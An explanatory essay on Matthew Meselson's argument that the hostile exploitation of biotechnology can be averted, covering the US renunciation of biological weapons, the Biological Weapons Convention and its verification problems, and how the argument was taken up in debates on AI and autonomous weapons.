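# Matthew Meselson's warning about the hostile use of biotechnology, and its application to AI

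## What Meselson argued

Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, argued in a talk and a series of papers between 1999 and 2002 that people might not turn biotechnology against one another if the leading states chose to prevent it. People had used every earlier major technology this way, including metals, explosives, engines, aircraft, electronics and nuclear energy. Writers on artificial intelligence later asked whether the same must happen with AI.

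Meselson became known as a scientist for an experiment with Franklin Stahl, which showed that when bacteria copy their DNA, each new molecule keeps one strand of the original double helix. From the 1960s he also worked on chemical and biological warfare, first as a consultant to US government agencies. He later co-founded the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on the control of these weapons, with Julian Perry Robinson of the University of Sussex. Carl Kaysen, the economist who introduced Meselson's 1999 talk, credited him with tracing an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk to a military site, and with showing that "yellow rain", which US officials had called a Soviet-supplied toxin weapon, was bee excrement.

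A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or toxin (a poison from a living thing) intended for hostile use, together with its means of delivery. Knowledge or equipment is dual-use when it serves both peaceful and hostile ends. A fermentor, for example, can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. A norm is a shared expectation that nobody may do a certain thing, and it can restrain states even where enforcement is weak. Meselson's phrase "hostile exploitation" means the intensive use of a technology to harm, coerce or subjugate people. It covers what a government does to its own citizens as well as what armies do to each other.

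### The versions of the text

Meselson first presented the argument to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on January 13, 1999. The Academy printed it that spring as *The Problem of Biological Weapons* (1999). In May 1999 he took a paper with the same title to a workshop in the Netherlands held by Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists who work on arms control. People usually quote Meselson (2000), *Averting the Hostile Exploitation of Biotechnology*, a four-page article in the June 2000 *CBW Conventions Bulletin*, the journal of the Harvard Sussex Program. Pugwash printed a nearly identical text in September 2001.

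Most of the changes between versions are small. The "leading states" of 1999 became the "major powers" of 2000, and "rogue governments" became "minor states". A more important change came in *Bioterror* (2002), a review essay first published in the *New York Review of Books* in December 2001. Meselson opened it with "virtually every major technology" where he had earlier written "every". He also dropped the word "intensively" and the list of examples.

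### The five premises

Meselson did not number his steps. Set out in order, the June 2000 argument has five premises:

1. People have intensively exploited every earlier major technology for hostile purposes as well as peaceful ones. The examples are metallurgy, explosives, internal combustion, aviation, electronics and nuclear energy.
2. Biotechnology will be a dominant technology of the twenty-first century.
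3. People have nonetheless seldom used disease and poison as weapons, although the means have existed for decades.
4. Hostile biotechnology would differ in kind from anything earlier, because it could put mass destruction in many hands and could manipulate cognition, development, reproduction and inheritance.
5. Whether this happens depends mainly on the major powers, and much less on cults, hate groups, lone killers or minor states.

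Meselson concluded from these that "it may be possible to reverse the usual course of things", but only if people understood that biological weapons are a problem above the security interests of any single state.

Taken alone, the first two premises suggest that the hostile use of biotechnology is inevitable. Meselson took *The Coming Explosion of Silent Weapons* (Rose, 1989), an essay by Commander Stephen Rose, to assume this. Rose wrote that when the United States disbanded its biological programme twenty years earlier, experts thought germs and toxins crude, uncontrollable and of little military value. Analysts had since begun to warn that such agents could become flexible weapons, perhaps more dangerous than nuclear arms. The essay won awards from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Naval War College. Meselson, whose 2000 text spells Rose's first name "Steven", called it "arresting"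 and quoted its remark that "far more development lies ahead than behind".

That reading may be a little unfair to Rose, since the lines Meselson quoted predict better weapons without predicting that anyone will use them. But Meselson's own argument is about whether the first leads to the second. He then asked "Is Commander Rose right?" and spent the rest of the article on reasons to think Rose might be wrong. Anyone who cites Meselson for the claim that biology will be weaponised is therefore crediting him with the view he was disputing. Analysts at the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, avoided this mistake. They quoted his opening lines in full, including the question, and presented them as "the central question" about the misuse of biology.

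### The record of restraint

The argument depends most on the third premise, because nothing else in it counts against the historical pattern. Meselson pointed out that several states had developed and stockpiled biological weapons during the Cold War, yet the only use he could find was by the Imperial Japanese Army in Manchuria, more than half a century earlier. He described a similar history for chemical weapons. Armies used them on a massive scale in the First World War. In the eighty years and hundreds of wars that followed, they used them in Ethiopia, China, Yemen and Vietnam, against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish towns, and in few other places. After the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in 1994 and 1995, some people feared a wave of imitators, but only hoaxes and a few minor crimes followed, nearly all in the United States.

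Meselson's claim that only Japan had used biological weapons was too strong. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), list smaller cases, including Rhodesian and South African use of biological agents against guerrillas. They add that covert assassinations with toxins may have gone unnoticed. But they also count Japan's use as the only large-scale one, so Meselson's claim that biological weapons have seldom been used still holds.

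The record on chemical weapons also complicates the first premise, but in a way that helps Meselson's case. Armies exploited chemical weapons intensively and then, for the most part, stopped using them, so people can apparently abandon the hostile use of a technology even after it has begun.

Meselson did not commit himself to an explanation of why people held back. "Whatever the reasons", he wrote, human beings have been willing to use and even venerate weapons that cut, bludgeon or blast, but have generally reviled those that work by disease and poison. In *The challenge of biological and chemical weapons*, a 1999 editorial for the World Health Organization's *Bulletin*, he counted this revulsion among the "powerful factors" at work and conceded that it was not quite universal. The May 1999 paper adds that a norm restrains the majority who accept it and also exposes anyone who rejects it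 to harsher consequences. Meselson thought that if Iraq had used biological weapons in the Gulf War of 1991, many would have seen the breach itself as grounds for drastic reprisal.

### Many hands and major powers

The fourth premise concerns the stakes of hostile use, not its likelihood. It explains why biotechnology deserves an exception when other technologies did not get one. Meselson observed that humanity has so far survived the hostile exploitation of everything else, but that biotechnology "would allow us even to change what we are". A state that could alter how people think or reproduce could repress them in ways that bombs do not allow.

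This premise is in tension with the fifth. If biotechnology puts mass destruction in many hands, it is unclear why the outcome should depend on a few large states. Meselson's answer appears in his explanation of why the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. He argued that the American programme was pioneering a technology that was hard to create but comparatively easy to copy. The difficulty is evident from the size of the research centre at Fort Detrick, Maryland, which had some 250 buildings and about 3,400 staff by the end of the Second World War. On this account, the major powers do the expensive early work, and smaller states can then copy the results.

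Major powers can also damage the norm more than anyone else. Meselson discussed Pentagon plans to use incapacitating germs in an invasion of Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis. He argued that breaking the norm could have exposed Americans to far greater dangers later, even if the germs had killed few people.

The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 caused eighteen confirmed cases and killed five people. Although they looked like evidence against his view, Meselson replied that the attacks were minuscule next to what the United States and the Soviet Union had once prepared. Later events gave him some support. Brookings' *Security in the Biological Century*, a 2008 book chapter, cites Bruce Ivins, the man accused of the attacks, as an apparent example of the danger from scientists inside state programmes, whose work gives them access to pathogens.

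But this answer holds only while the first step stays expensive. If a small group could build a weapon without a state programme to copy or steal from, the fifth premise would be much weaker. The first half of the fourth premise comes close to predicting that small groups will gain this ability.

### Testing the historical generalisation

Aviation clearly fits Meselson's claim that people have intensively exploited every major technology for hostile purposes. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, an Italian pilot dropped bombs in Libya in 1911, and by 1945 bombers had burned down whole cities.

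The telephone is a less clear case. It injures nobody, but armies in the First World War used field telephones to direct artillery, and secret police have tapped phone lines. Meselson would probably have to count it, because internal combustion and electronics are on his list for much the same reason. An engine, for example, does harm by moving a tank. But if this kind of support counts, so does tinned food, and the premise then means only that armies use what is useful.

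Anaesthesia is harder to reconcile with the premise. Surgeons have relied on it since the 1840s, and it is a major technology by any ordinary standard. It has had hostile, or at least violent, uses. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol into a Moscow theatre to subdue hostage-takers, and more than a hundred hostages died. But such episodes are rare and do not amount to intensive exploitation. A defender of the premise must say either that anaesthesia is an exception or that it is not "major". The second reply needs a definition of "major" that does not depend on hostile use, and Meselson gave none. His six examples are all industrial technologies that armies bought in bulk, and some depend on others, as aircraft depend on engines and metals. None comes from medicine, whose technologies are the most similar to biotechnology.

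"Exploited" is also ambiguous. States have used nuclear weapons in war twice, both times in August 1945, so if nuclear energy belongs on the list, it is largely because of the stockpiles and threats that followed. But if stockpiling counts as exploitation, governments had already exploited microbiology by the 1960s, and Meselson's question would have come too late. The best way to make his argument consistent is to emphasise coercion. Nuclear states advertise their arsenals and frighten each other with them, whereas governments have nearly always hidden their biological programmes, which makes those programmes ill-suited to threatening others.

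The Brookings chapter quotes two experts on biological weapons who make a narrower claim, that they know of "no major technology with military utility" that has escaped vigorous hostile exploitation. This largely rules out anaesthesia as a counterexample, but it risks being circular. If the evidence that a technology has military utility is that armies exploited it, the claim is true by definition and gives no basis for predicting what will happen with biotechnology. To avoid this, one has to judge utility beforehand by some other means, such as field trials. The United States ran such trials, and Meselson reported that they showed biological weapons were subject to "substantial operational uncertainties" but could kill people, livestock and crops over large areas. If that amounts to military utility, biological weapons are themselves a partial counterexample, because states built them but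 hardly used them.

Meselson's 2002 revision has two opposing effects. "Virtually every" allows exceptions, which makes the claim safer. Dropping "intensively" means that less hostile use is enough for a technology to count, so even occasional abuse of anaesthetics might qualify.

None of this weakens the argument much. Meselson needed the premise only to show that technologies are usually put to hostile use and that avoiding this would take effort, and a strong tendency is enough to show that. A law without exceptions would have made his case weaker, because he wanted to persuade people that biotechnology could be an exception.

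### Whether science drives weapons programmes

Cross and Carus raise a different challenge, concluding that there is currently little reason to expect advances in the life sciences to push states into a biological arms race. By their count, only about two dozen countries have had organised biological weapons programmes since the start of the twentieth century, with a peak of ten at one time in the late 1970s. Most employed fewer than a hundred people and never had an effective weapon. Influential scientific advisers often talked governments into starting them, with only vague ideas of what the weapons would be for. Cross and Carus therefore argue that whether states pursue biological weapons depends mainly on military utility rather than scientific progress, and that norms play a real but secondary role.

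Meselson's premises are that advances in biology widen what people could do and that governments decide whether to do it. His argument therefore does not require science to drive hostile use. In the WHO editorial he dismissed "media hyperbole" about genetically engineered weapons, because the United States had already developed, tested and produced dreadful biological weapons by 1960 without any genetic engineering. He took forty years of capability with almost no use as evidence that capability does not determine use. Cross and Carus agree with him on that point, and Rose disagrees.

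Cross and Carus disagree with Meselson about the reason for the restraint. They argue that states readily sign treaties banning weapons they consider useless, so the treaties may reflect a lack of interest more than they cause it. They add that the norms have arguably been challenged more over time, without a matching rise in the number of programmes. Part of their case may be circular in the same way as the narrowed generalisation, because they infer that the weapons had little utility from how rarely they were used. The small, ineffective programmes are better evidence, but the American and Soviet programmes were neither small nor ineffective, and these two matter most for Meselson's fifth premise. Meselson also considered utility, writing that the American programme created new threats to the country with "no compensating utility or benefit". Cross and Carus also take the secrecy of nearly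 all programmes as a sign that governments do feel the norm.

Which explanation is right affects whether states will keep holding back as the science improves. If they held back mainly because germs made bad weapons, they would lose that reason once biological weapons became controllable and precise, as Rose expected. If revulsion and the norm against these weapons independently restrained states, that restraint could last even as the weapons improved. Twentieth-century history can't settle the question, because for nearly all of that period the weapons were both unreliable and reviled.

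## How biological weapons were banned, and how well the ban has held

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins. Specialists call this a renunciation because Nixon set no conditions and did not wait for the Soviet Union or any other country to do the same.

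The US programme that Nixon closed was large and, by its own standards, successful. In *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), a review of a history of the programme, the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker wrote that it had stockpiled seven agents by the late 1960s. In the 1950s its planners secretly released non-infectious clouds 173 times in Minneapolis, St. Louis and Winnipeg, chosen because they resembled Soviet cities. Meselson reported that the work culminated in a major series of animal trials in the South Pacific in 1968.

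### The argument against cheap weapons

Meselson first saw the programme in 1963, during a summer as a consultant to the new US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency assigned him nuclear weapons in Europe, but he told his superior that he knew nothing about them and asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead. On a tour of Fort Detrick, he came to a seven-storey building with fake windows. His guide said the Army made anthrax there, and Meselson asked why. He recalled in the Future of Life Institute podcast *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019) that the guide said biological weapons were a lot cheaper than nuclear ones.

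Meselson soon decided that the low price of biological weapons was the best reason to stop developing them. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which few other countries could afford. A cheap weapon of similar power would add little to American strength, but it would let a poor enemy do far more harm to the United States. In a later interview, Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he asked what would happen if anyone could make hydrogen bombs for a dollar apiece. The American work was easy to copy, so each success made it more likely that weapons this cheap and powerful would become widely available.

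A hawk could accept this argument, because it does not depend on moral revulsion or on trusting the Soviet Union. It also explains why Nixon publicly renounced the weapons as well as cancelling the programme. A quiet cancellation would have saved money but would not have discouraged other states. Meselson wrote that the United States had to renounce the weapons "convincingly" and then work to stop other states from acquiring them, which it could hardly do while making them itself.

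Meselson also campaigned because he disliked seeing his own science perverted and feared that germs would allow a war with no clear beginning or end, in which one country secretly damaged another's crops or people for years. But he thought the argument about cost would persuade officials. He planned his campaign the way he would plan an experiment. Only the president could end the programme, so he worked back from there to the people who advised presidents. He studied the subject until he could out-argue the programme's own scientists in public, and an editor at the *Washington Post* gave him the names of some thirty science journalists to contact.

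Meselson was also lucky that Henry Kissinger, who became Nixon's national security adviser in 1969, had worked in the building next to his at Harvard. He wrote short papers for Kissinger that gave the best case for and against every option, because a president has to choose among options and will distrust a paper that argues for only one. It also helped that in 1968 nerve gas from an Army test in Utah killed thousands of sheep, and the press and Congress began asking about programmes they had barely known existed.

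The decision on toxins shows how little the military details could matter. Nixon could renounce all toxins, keep them all, or renounce those made by living things while keeping the option of synthesising toxins in a laboratory. Kissinger's paper recommended the third option. Meselson argued for renouncing them all. In a section on the president's authority and credibility, he borrowed a line from a *Washington Post* editorial about how a president could renounce typhoid and then embrace botulism. According to Meselson, Kissinger later said that this section had decided the matter.

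### Revulsion or military indifference

Meselson's recollections give some support to Cross and Carus's view that states hold back from biological weapons mainly because the weapons are not much use. At Fort Detrick, a branch of the Army developed the weapons and then had to persuade one of the services to buy them. According to the Future of Life Institute interview, none wanted to. The Air Force could not calculate how many aircraft it would need to infect a given number of people. The Army worried about infecting its own soldiers, and the Navy about keeping its ships clean. Hardly anyone in the office responsible for these weapons rose above colonel, which Meselson took as a sign of how little the military cared about the weapons.

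This is compatible with what he wrote about the deadly results of the field trials, because a weapon can be deadly without being useful to a military planner. An air force needs to know how many aircraft to send, while a terrorist group, or a poor state that wants to frighten a rich one, can tolerate much more uncertainty. Biological weapons were therefore worth less to the United States than to its possible enemies, which made them unusually easy for the country to give up.

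Ed Regis, whose history of the American programme Tucker was reviewing, went further and called biological weapons "exceedingly poor weapons". Regis argued that an effective weapon makes a visible display of force, whereas germs are silent and slow. Tucker disagreed, arguing that an invisible weapon may be more frightening. Veterans of the 1991 Gulf War said the threat of an Iraqi germ attack was among the most stressful parts of their service. Tucker thought moral repugnance had played a key role, since efforts to outlaw poisoned weapons go back to the Middle Ages.

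Tucker also disputed the reasons Nixon gave in public. Nixon called the weapons unpredictable and warned of global epidemics. But the weapons had been fairly predictable in field trials, and none of the stockpiled agents spread from person to person. Tucker suspected that Nixon wanted to persuade poorer countries that such weapons were not worth the effort. If so, their reputation for uselessness comes partly from American policy, which makes it weaker evidence of what they could do.

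Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons is a better test, because he reviewed them together with biological weapons. The public had at least as much reason to object to chemical weapons, since the Utah accident involved nerve gas. Yet Nixon renounced only their first use and kept the stockpile. When the National Security Council met on November 18, 1969, nearly all his advisers favoured ending the biological programme and keeping the chemical one. Only General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued for keeping both. Even Meselson thought the United States needed chemical weapons until the Soviet Union gave up its own, because an army can slow its enemy down by forcing it into gas masks and protective suits.

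So public revulsion was not enough to end a programme that the military valued. It may still have helped prevent the use of biological and chemical weapons, although fear of retaliation could explain much of the restraint with chemical weapons.

The two explanations predict different outcomes for a weapon that armies want. If bans depend on revulsion, a strong enough public reaction could produce one over the generals' objections. If they depend on how useful the weapon is, states will keep it unless they can confirm that their rivals have given it up. The history of chemical weapons fits the second prediction better, because governments didn't ban them until 1993 and insisted on inspections when they did.

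### What the treaty forbids

Nixon also supported a British proposal for an international ban. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited the use of biological weapons in war, but it allowed states to make and store them, and the United States had never ratified it. The British proposal led to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, which took effect in 1975 and was the first worldwide treaty to prohibit an entire class of weapons.

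Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". ("Prophylactic" means preventing disease.) Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion because it bans agents according to their purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, but not to fill a bomb. Article I also forbids equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

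The general purpose criterion covers organisms that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972. If the drafters had listed forbidden organisms instead, the list would have gone out of date. The criterion's disadvantage is that an inspector cannot see a purpose. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2002, pointed out that often the only way to judge whether a state is complying is to judge what it intends.

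The treaty also did very little to help anyone make that judgement. It created no organisation, inspectors or penalties. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 1986 and 1991 the parties to the treaty agreed to exchange information about their vaccine plants, defence programmes and unusual outbreaks of disease. Only 70 of the 139 parties submitted anything between 1987 and 1995, and only 11 did so every time.

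The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, had about 200 trained inspectors by 1999. They had carried out some 350 inspections, including visits to 34 storage sites holding about eight million munitions. Chemical companies helped design the procedures. According to the Statecraft interview, Monsanto and DuPont lent staff to the negotiations, partly because the industry wanted to improve its public image.

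### What inspections are for

Meselson thought a treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention served three purposes. It defines the norm, it keeps law-abiding states from edging past the limits under pressure, and its inspections threaten to expose cheats in a way that other governments would find harder to ignore. The BWC defines the norm well, but without inspections it is much weaker at the other two.

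Meselson said in the Future of Life Institute interview that other states need only a reasonable chance of finding "even one" violation, provided the penalty for it is heavy. This was his answer to the common objection that inspectors could never find every hidden weapon, and he credited the idea to people who worked on nuclear treaties.

A simple calculation shows why this can work. Suppose a state has ten secret sites, and its rivals have a 10 percent chance of discovering each one, independently of the others. The chance that all ten stay hidden is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the rivals have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. If the state has only one site, their chance falls to 10 percent. The method is therefore better at catching large programmes than small ones, which fits Meselson's view that the major powers matter most.

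It is harder to apply to germs than to missiles. A banned missile is easy to recognize as a weapon, but a fermentor in a secret building might be for making vaccines, so finding one suspicious site may only start an argument about its purpose.

Meselson still thought that an unverified treaty was better than none. He told Statecraft about a former Soviet negotiator who asked him to imagine a committee deciding whether to start a secret weapons programme. Someone from the foreign ministry asks what will happen if the other side finds out, since their own leader would have lied to another head of state. The treaty makes that question harder to dismiss. This is plausible, but the treaty evidently didn't stop Soviet officials from going ahead with a secret programme.

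### Violations and failed repairs

The Soviet Union signed the BWC but kept preparing to use biological weapons on a large scale. Former officials of its programme said they had believed Nixon's renunciation was a hoax to hide a secret American effort. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union built a plant for making anthrax weapons at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant's former director said it never produced a stockpile, but Meselson had no doubt that it was meant to begin production at short notice.

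In April 1979 anthrax escaped from the military site at Sverdlovsk, killing nearly 70 people downwind and sheep as far as 50 kilometres away. A single discovery like this should expose a violator, yet it led to no serious penalty. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson considered that explanation plausible until he could investigate in the city in 1992. That year Russia declared that work on mass production and dispersal had run from the mid-1960s to 1975, which is hard to reconcile with an accident in 1979.

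Regis concluded from the Soviet violations that Nixon had been naive. Tucker thought this too harsh, because many more states would probably have sought the weapons if the United States had kept its own. Nobody can test his claim, but the Soviet programme is not good evidence against the renunciation. Meselson argued that the American weapons were bad for the United States, which would have been true whether or not the Soviet Union cheated. The Soviet case shows that a state can renounce its weapons sincerely and still not be believed, especially if it doesn't invite inspectors.

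Negotiators spent years trying to add inspections to the treaty. In April 2001 their chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a protocol under which states would declare their most sensitive facilities. Inspectors would visit some of these at random and could investigate suspicious sites, declared or not, at short notice. The Bush administration found 37 serious problems with the text and withdrew from the talks on July 25, 2001. It argued that the protocol would miss violators, create a false sense of security, burden American companies and expose biodefence secrets. Issues in Science and Technology reported that other governments admitted the text had flaws but considered it a reasonable compromise.

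The objection about false security has some force. Meselson told Statecraft that a protocol critics could show to be useless might do more harm than good, because it would draw attention to how easy it was to cheat. He was less impressed by the objection about industry. Roy Vagelos, who had run the drug company Merck, told him that the company would have welcomed inspections, since its valuable secrets were in its research laboratories and not its factories. Vagelos was only one executive, and his reasoning would not apply to inspections of the laboratories. By the time he spoke to Meselson, the United States had already withdrawn.

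Meselson and Robinson had meanwhile been working on a different weakness in the BWC. The treaty binds states, so an official who runs a secret programme may have nothing to fear from his own government. In *International Criminalization of Biological Weapons*, Meselson (1997) described a draft convention from the Harvard Sussex Program that would make it a crime for anyone, including a head of state, to order or knowingly take part in making or using biological or chemical weapons. Every member state would have to prosecute or extradite any suspect on its territory, wherever the crime took place, so a scientist who was safe at home would risk arrest abroad. Treaties on hijacking, hostage-taking and torture already worked this way.

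The proposal would apply to terrorists as well as officials, so it partly addresses the problem of a technology available to many people. Governments have never adopted it. In 2017 the members of the International Criminal Court added the use of biological weapons to its list of war crimes, but the amendment does not cover developing or possessing them.

### The ban in 2026

The treaty now has 189 members (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*), up from about 140 when Meselson wrote in 1999. Membership is weak evidence of compliance, and most public accusations still come from individual governments. In April 2025 the US State Department reported that China's military had continued biological and toxin research with possible military uses, and was using AI in the work. The department also raised concerns about research in Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to The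 Washington Times (2025).

These findings deserve attention, but American accusations have been wrong before, as with "yellow rain". In November 2001 the United States also accused Iraq of violating the treaty, but after the 2003 invasion American investigators found no active biological weapons programme. An independent inspectorate could help identify violators and clear states that had been wrongly accused.

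Talks on strengthening the treaty have moved slowly. A working group set up in 2022 failed to finish its report in December 2025, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which ended after a day. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) described some progress in August on a body to review new science. Some states still wanted to make transfers of biological materials and technology easier, while others wanted to remain free to restrict them.

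The group's final session opened in Geneva on December 7, 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He urged them to agree on their recommendations that week so that a review conference could adopt them in 2027. The recommendations include what Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* called a path towards stronger verification. The draft of December 2025 proposed another working group to develop possible measures, so inspections would remain some way off even if the delegates succeed.

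The United States has proposed a different approach. On September 23, 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead other countries in enforcing the BWC and would develop an AI system for verification "that everyone can trust". This was a surprise after more than two decades of American resistance to verification. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised the treaty's members to use the political opening and worry less about the details.

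The idea came with few details. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological disarmament, described the event in Geneva that December at which American officials explained it. They suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The senior official, Thomas DiNanno, mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The delegation submitted no working paper.

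Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI can still help the members collect and compare information, though it cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to. In the earlier calculation, if better analysis raised the chance of discovering each secret site from 10 to 20 percent, the chance of finding at least one out of ten would rise from 65 to 89 percent.

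False alarms make it difficult to screen laboratories with software. If software screened 10,000 lawful laboratories and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, 100 would come under suspicion. Because the BWC bans work based on its purpose, data from outside would often not be enough to clear them. Inspectors would have to visit, and the treaty still gives them no right to do so.

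## How the argument reached the debate about AI

Meselson's argument entered the debate about AI before he published its best-known version. In April 2000, two months before the *CBW Conventions Bulletin* printed his article, *Wired* magazine ran Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, cited Meselson's January 1999 talk in a note.

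### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things from individual atoms and molecules) and robotics, by which he mainly meant machines as intelligent as people. He thought such machines might exist by about 2030. Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials, and the biological and chemical weapons programmes of the twentieth century had tended to be large. By contrast, the new technologies would need only knowledge, so individuals and small groups could misuse them. Joy also wrote that a bomb "is blown up only once", whereas the products of these technologies could copy themselves, so one robot could become many.

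He considered and rejected defensive shields and escape into space. A shield strong enough to stop runaway nanomachines might attack living things, much as an immune system can attack its own body. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, his term for not developing the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

As evidence that people could do this, he cited the American decision to give up biological weapons, which he called a "shining example". Like Meselson, he attributed the decision to how easily others could have copied the weapons.

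The precedent supports less than Joy wanted, because Nixon gave up a weapon but kept the science behind it, while Joy wanted to limit the knowledge itself. This followed from his premise that knowledge alone could cause a disaster, in which case forbidding the weapon would not help much if the knowledge were still published. The American renunciation also made sense because a state programme was doing the expensive early work, and a president could close it. In Joy's three fields, companies were doing that work for profit.

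He saw that this would make cheating harder to detect, because inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from ordinary commercial research. He called for a system like the one for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as laboratories, although no such system existed for biological weapons.

Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. The idea has promise because an insider often knows the purpose of research when an inspector cannot tell. He proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the subject as an extension of its work with Pugwash. Meselson had presented his argument to both bodies in 1999.

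### Kurzweil's reply

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book on intelligent machines had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real but objected to giving up whole fields. He thought nobody could stop nanotechnology, because it followed from a trend towards smaller parts in every branch of engineering rather than from a single project, and any country or company that dropped out would commit "economic suicide". He argued that stopping biotechnology would deny treatment to people with cancer, and that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists might have the expertise to themselves.

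Kurzweil recommended "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Under one proposed guideline, engineers would not build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Regulators, police surveillance and technical defences would deal with the remaining dangers. He took some comfort from the example of computer viruses, because he thought the harm they did was less than 0.1 percent of the benefit from computers and networks.

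The history of biological weapons fits Kurzweil's proposal better than Joy's, although Joy was the one who cited it, because states gave up one harmful use of biology and kept the science. But that history also counts against the claim that development can't be stopped, because governments can close down one branch of a science while the rest grows quickly. By Cross and Carus's count, the number of biological weapons programmes peaked in the late 1970s, and biology has advanced enormously since then.

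Kurzweil's warning about underground work has mixed support. The Soviet programme continued in secret after 1972, but a government ran it, and it was evading the kind of narrow ban he favoured. Computer viruses are a poor test case, because people can repair an infected computer and learn from each attack. Kurzweil replied that society would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. That is probably true, but such a response would not help the first victims. His examples of fine-grained relinquishment all came from nanotechnology, and he never said what developers of intelligent machines should give up.

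Joy had written that the world was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that courts, regulators, markets and protesters were the brakes. In 1974 experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100. Genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable until European regulators and Indian protesters obstructed them. These are good examples against claims that a technology is inevitable, whether the claims are hopeful or fearful. But this kind of pressure works on products the public can see, and it did nothing about the secret Soviet laboratories. Brown and Duguid also mocked computer processing of human language as always being about to arrive, and it has since arrived.

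### The campaign against autonomous weapons

AI researchers took up the biological comparison in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The letter gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria, and it excludes cruise missiles, and drones whose targets a person chooses. More than 34,000 people have signed the letter. A copy from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among them.

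The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", but not for limits on AI research or on every military use of AI.

The signatories did not mention Meselson, but they shared his view that the major powers would decide the outcome. They wrote that an arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any of those powers pushed ahead. Because the weapons needed no rare materials, the signatories expected them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and warlords. They also feared that dictators would use the weapons against their own people, a use that Meselson meant his phrase "hostile exploitation" to cover.

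They compared their profession with chemistry and biology. Most chemists and biologists have no interest in building weapons, they wrote, and neither do most AI researchers, who also do not want a public backlash against their field. This may well be true, but weapons programmes never needed most biologists to take part, and it was often scientists who persuaded governments to start them. The comparison works better as a prediction about who will campaign for a ban, since scientists like Meselson helped bring about the ban on biological weapons.

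Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the letter, drew more closely on Nixon's decision. He described his campaign in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. When he addressed diplomats in Geneva in 2015, he appealed to governments' self-interest because he did not expect moral arguments to sway governments that distrusted one another's morals. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range, and he imagined a million of them in one shipping container.

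Russell argued that the United States and Britain had already accepted the case against cheap weapons of mass destruction. American biologists and chemists had made that case to President Lyndon Johnson in 1966, before Nixon acted on it and Britain proposed a treaty. The American and British delegates in Geneva were not pleased. Russell suspected that they wanted to stay ahead of any enemy that developed AI weapons, whereas most of Nixon's advisers had seen no such advantage in biological weapons.

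### What Meselson told Tegmark

In 2019 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, asked Meselson on the institute's podcast what campaigners against autonomous weapons could learn from the opposition he had faced. Meselson said there had not been much, because biological and chemical weapons "didn't have a lot of boosters". He added, unprompted, that treaties on "war between robots" might be much more difficult, though he said, "I haven't thought about it".

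The host, Ariel Conn, raised the concern that a ban might hold back AI research. Meselson replied that military work usually slows basic science by taking scientists away from it. Francis Crick, for example, worked on magnetic torpedoes before he worked on DNA.

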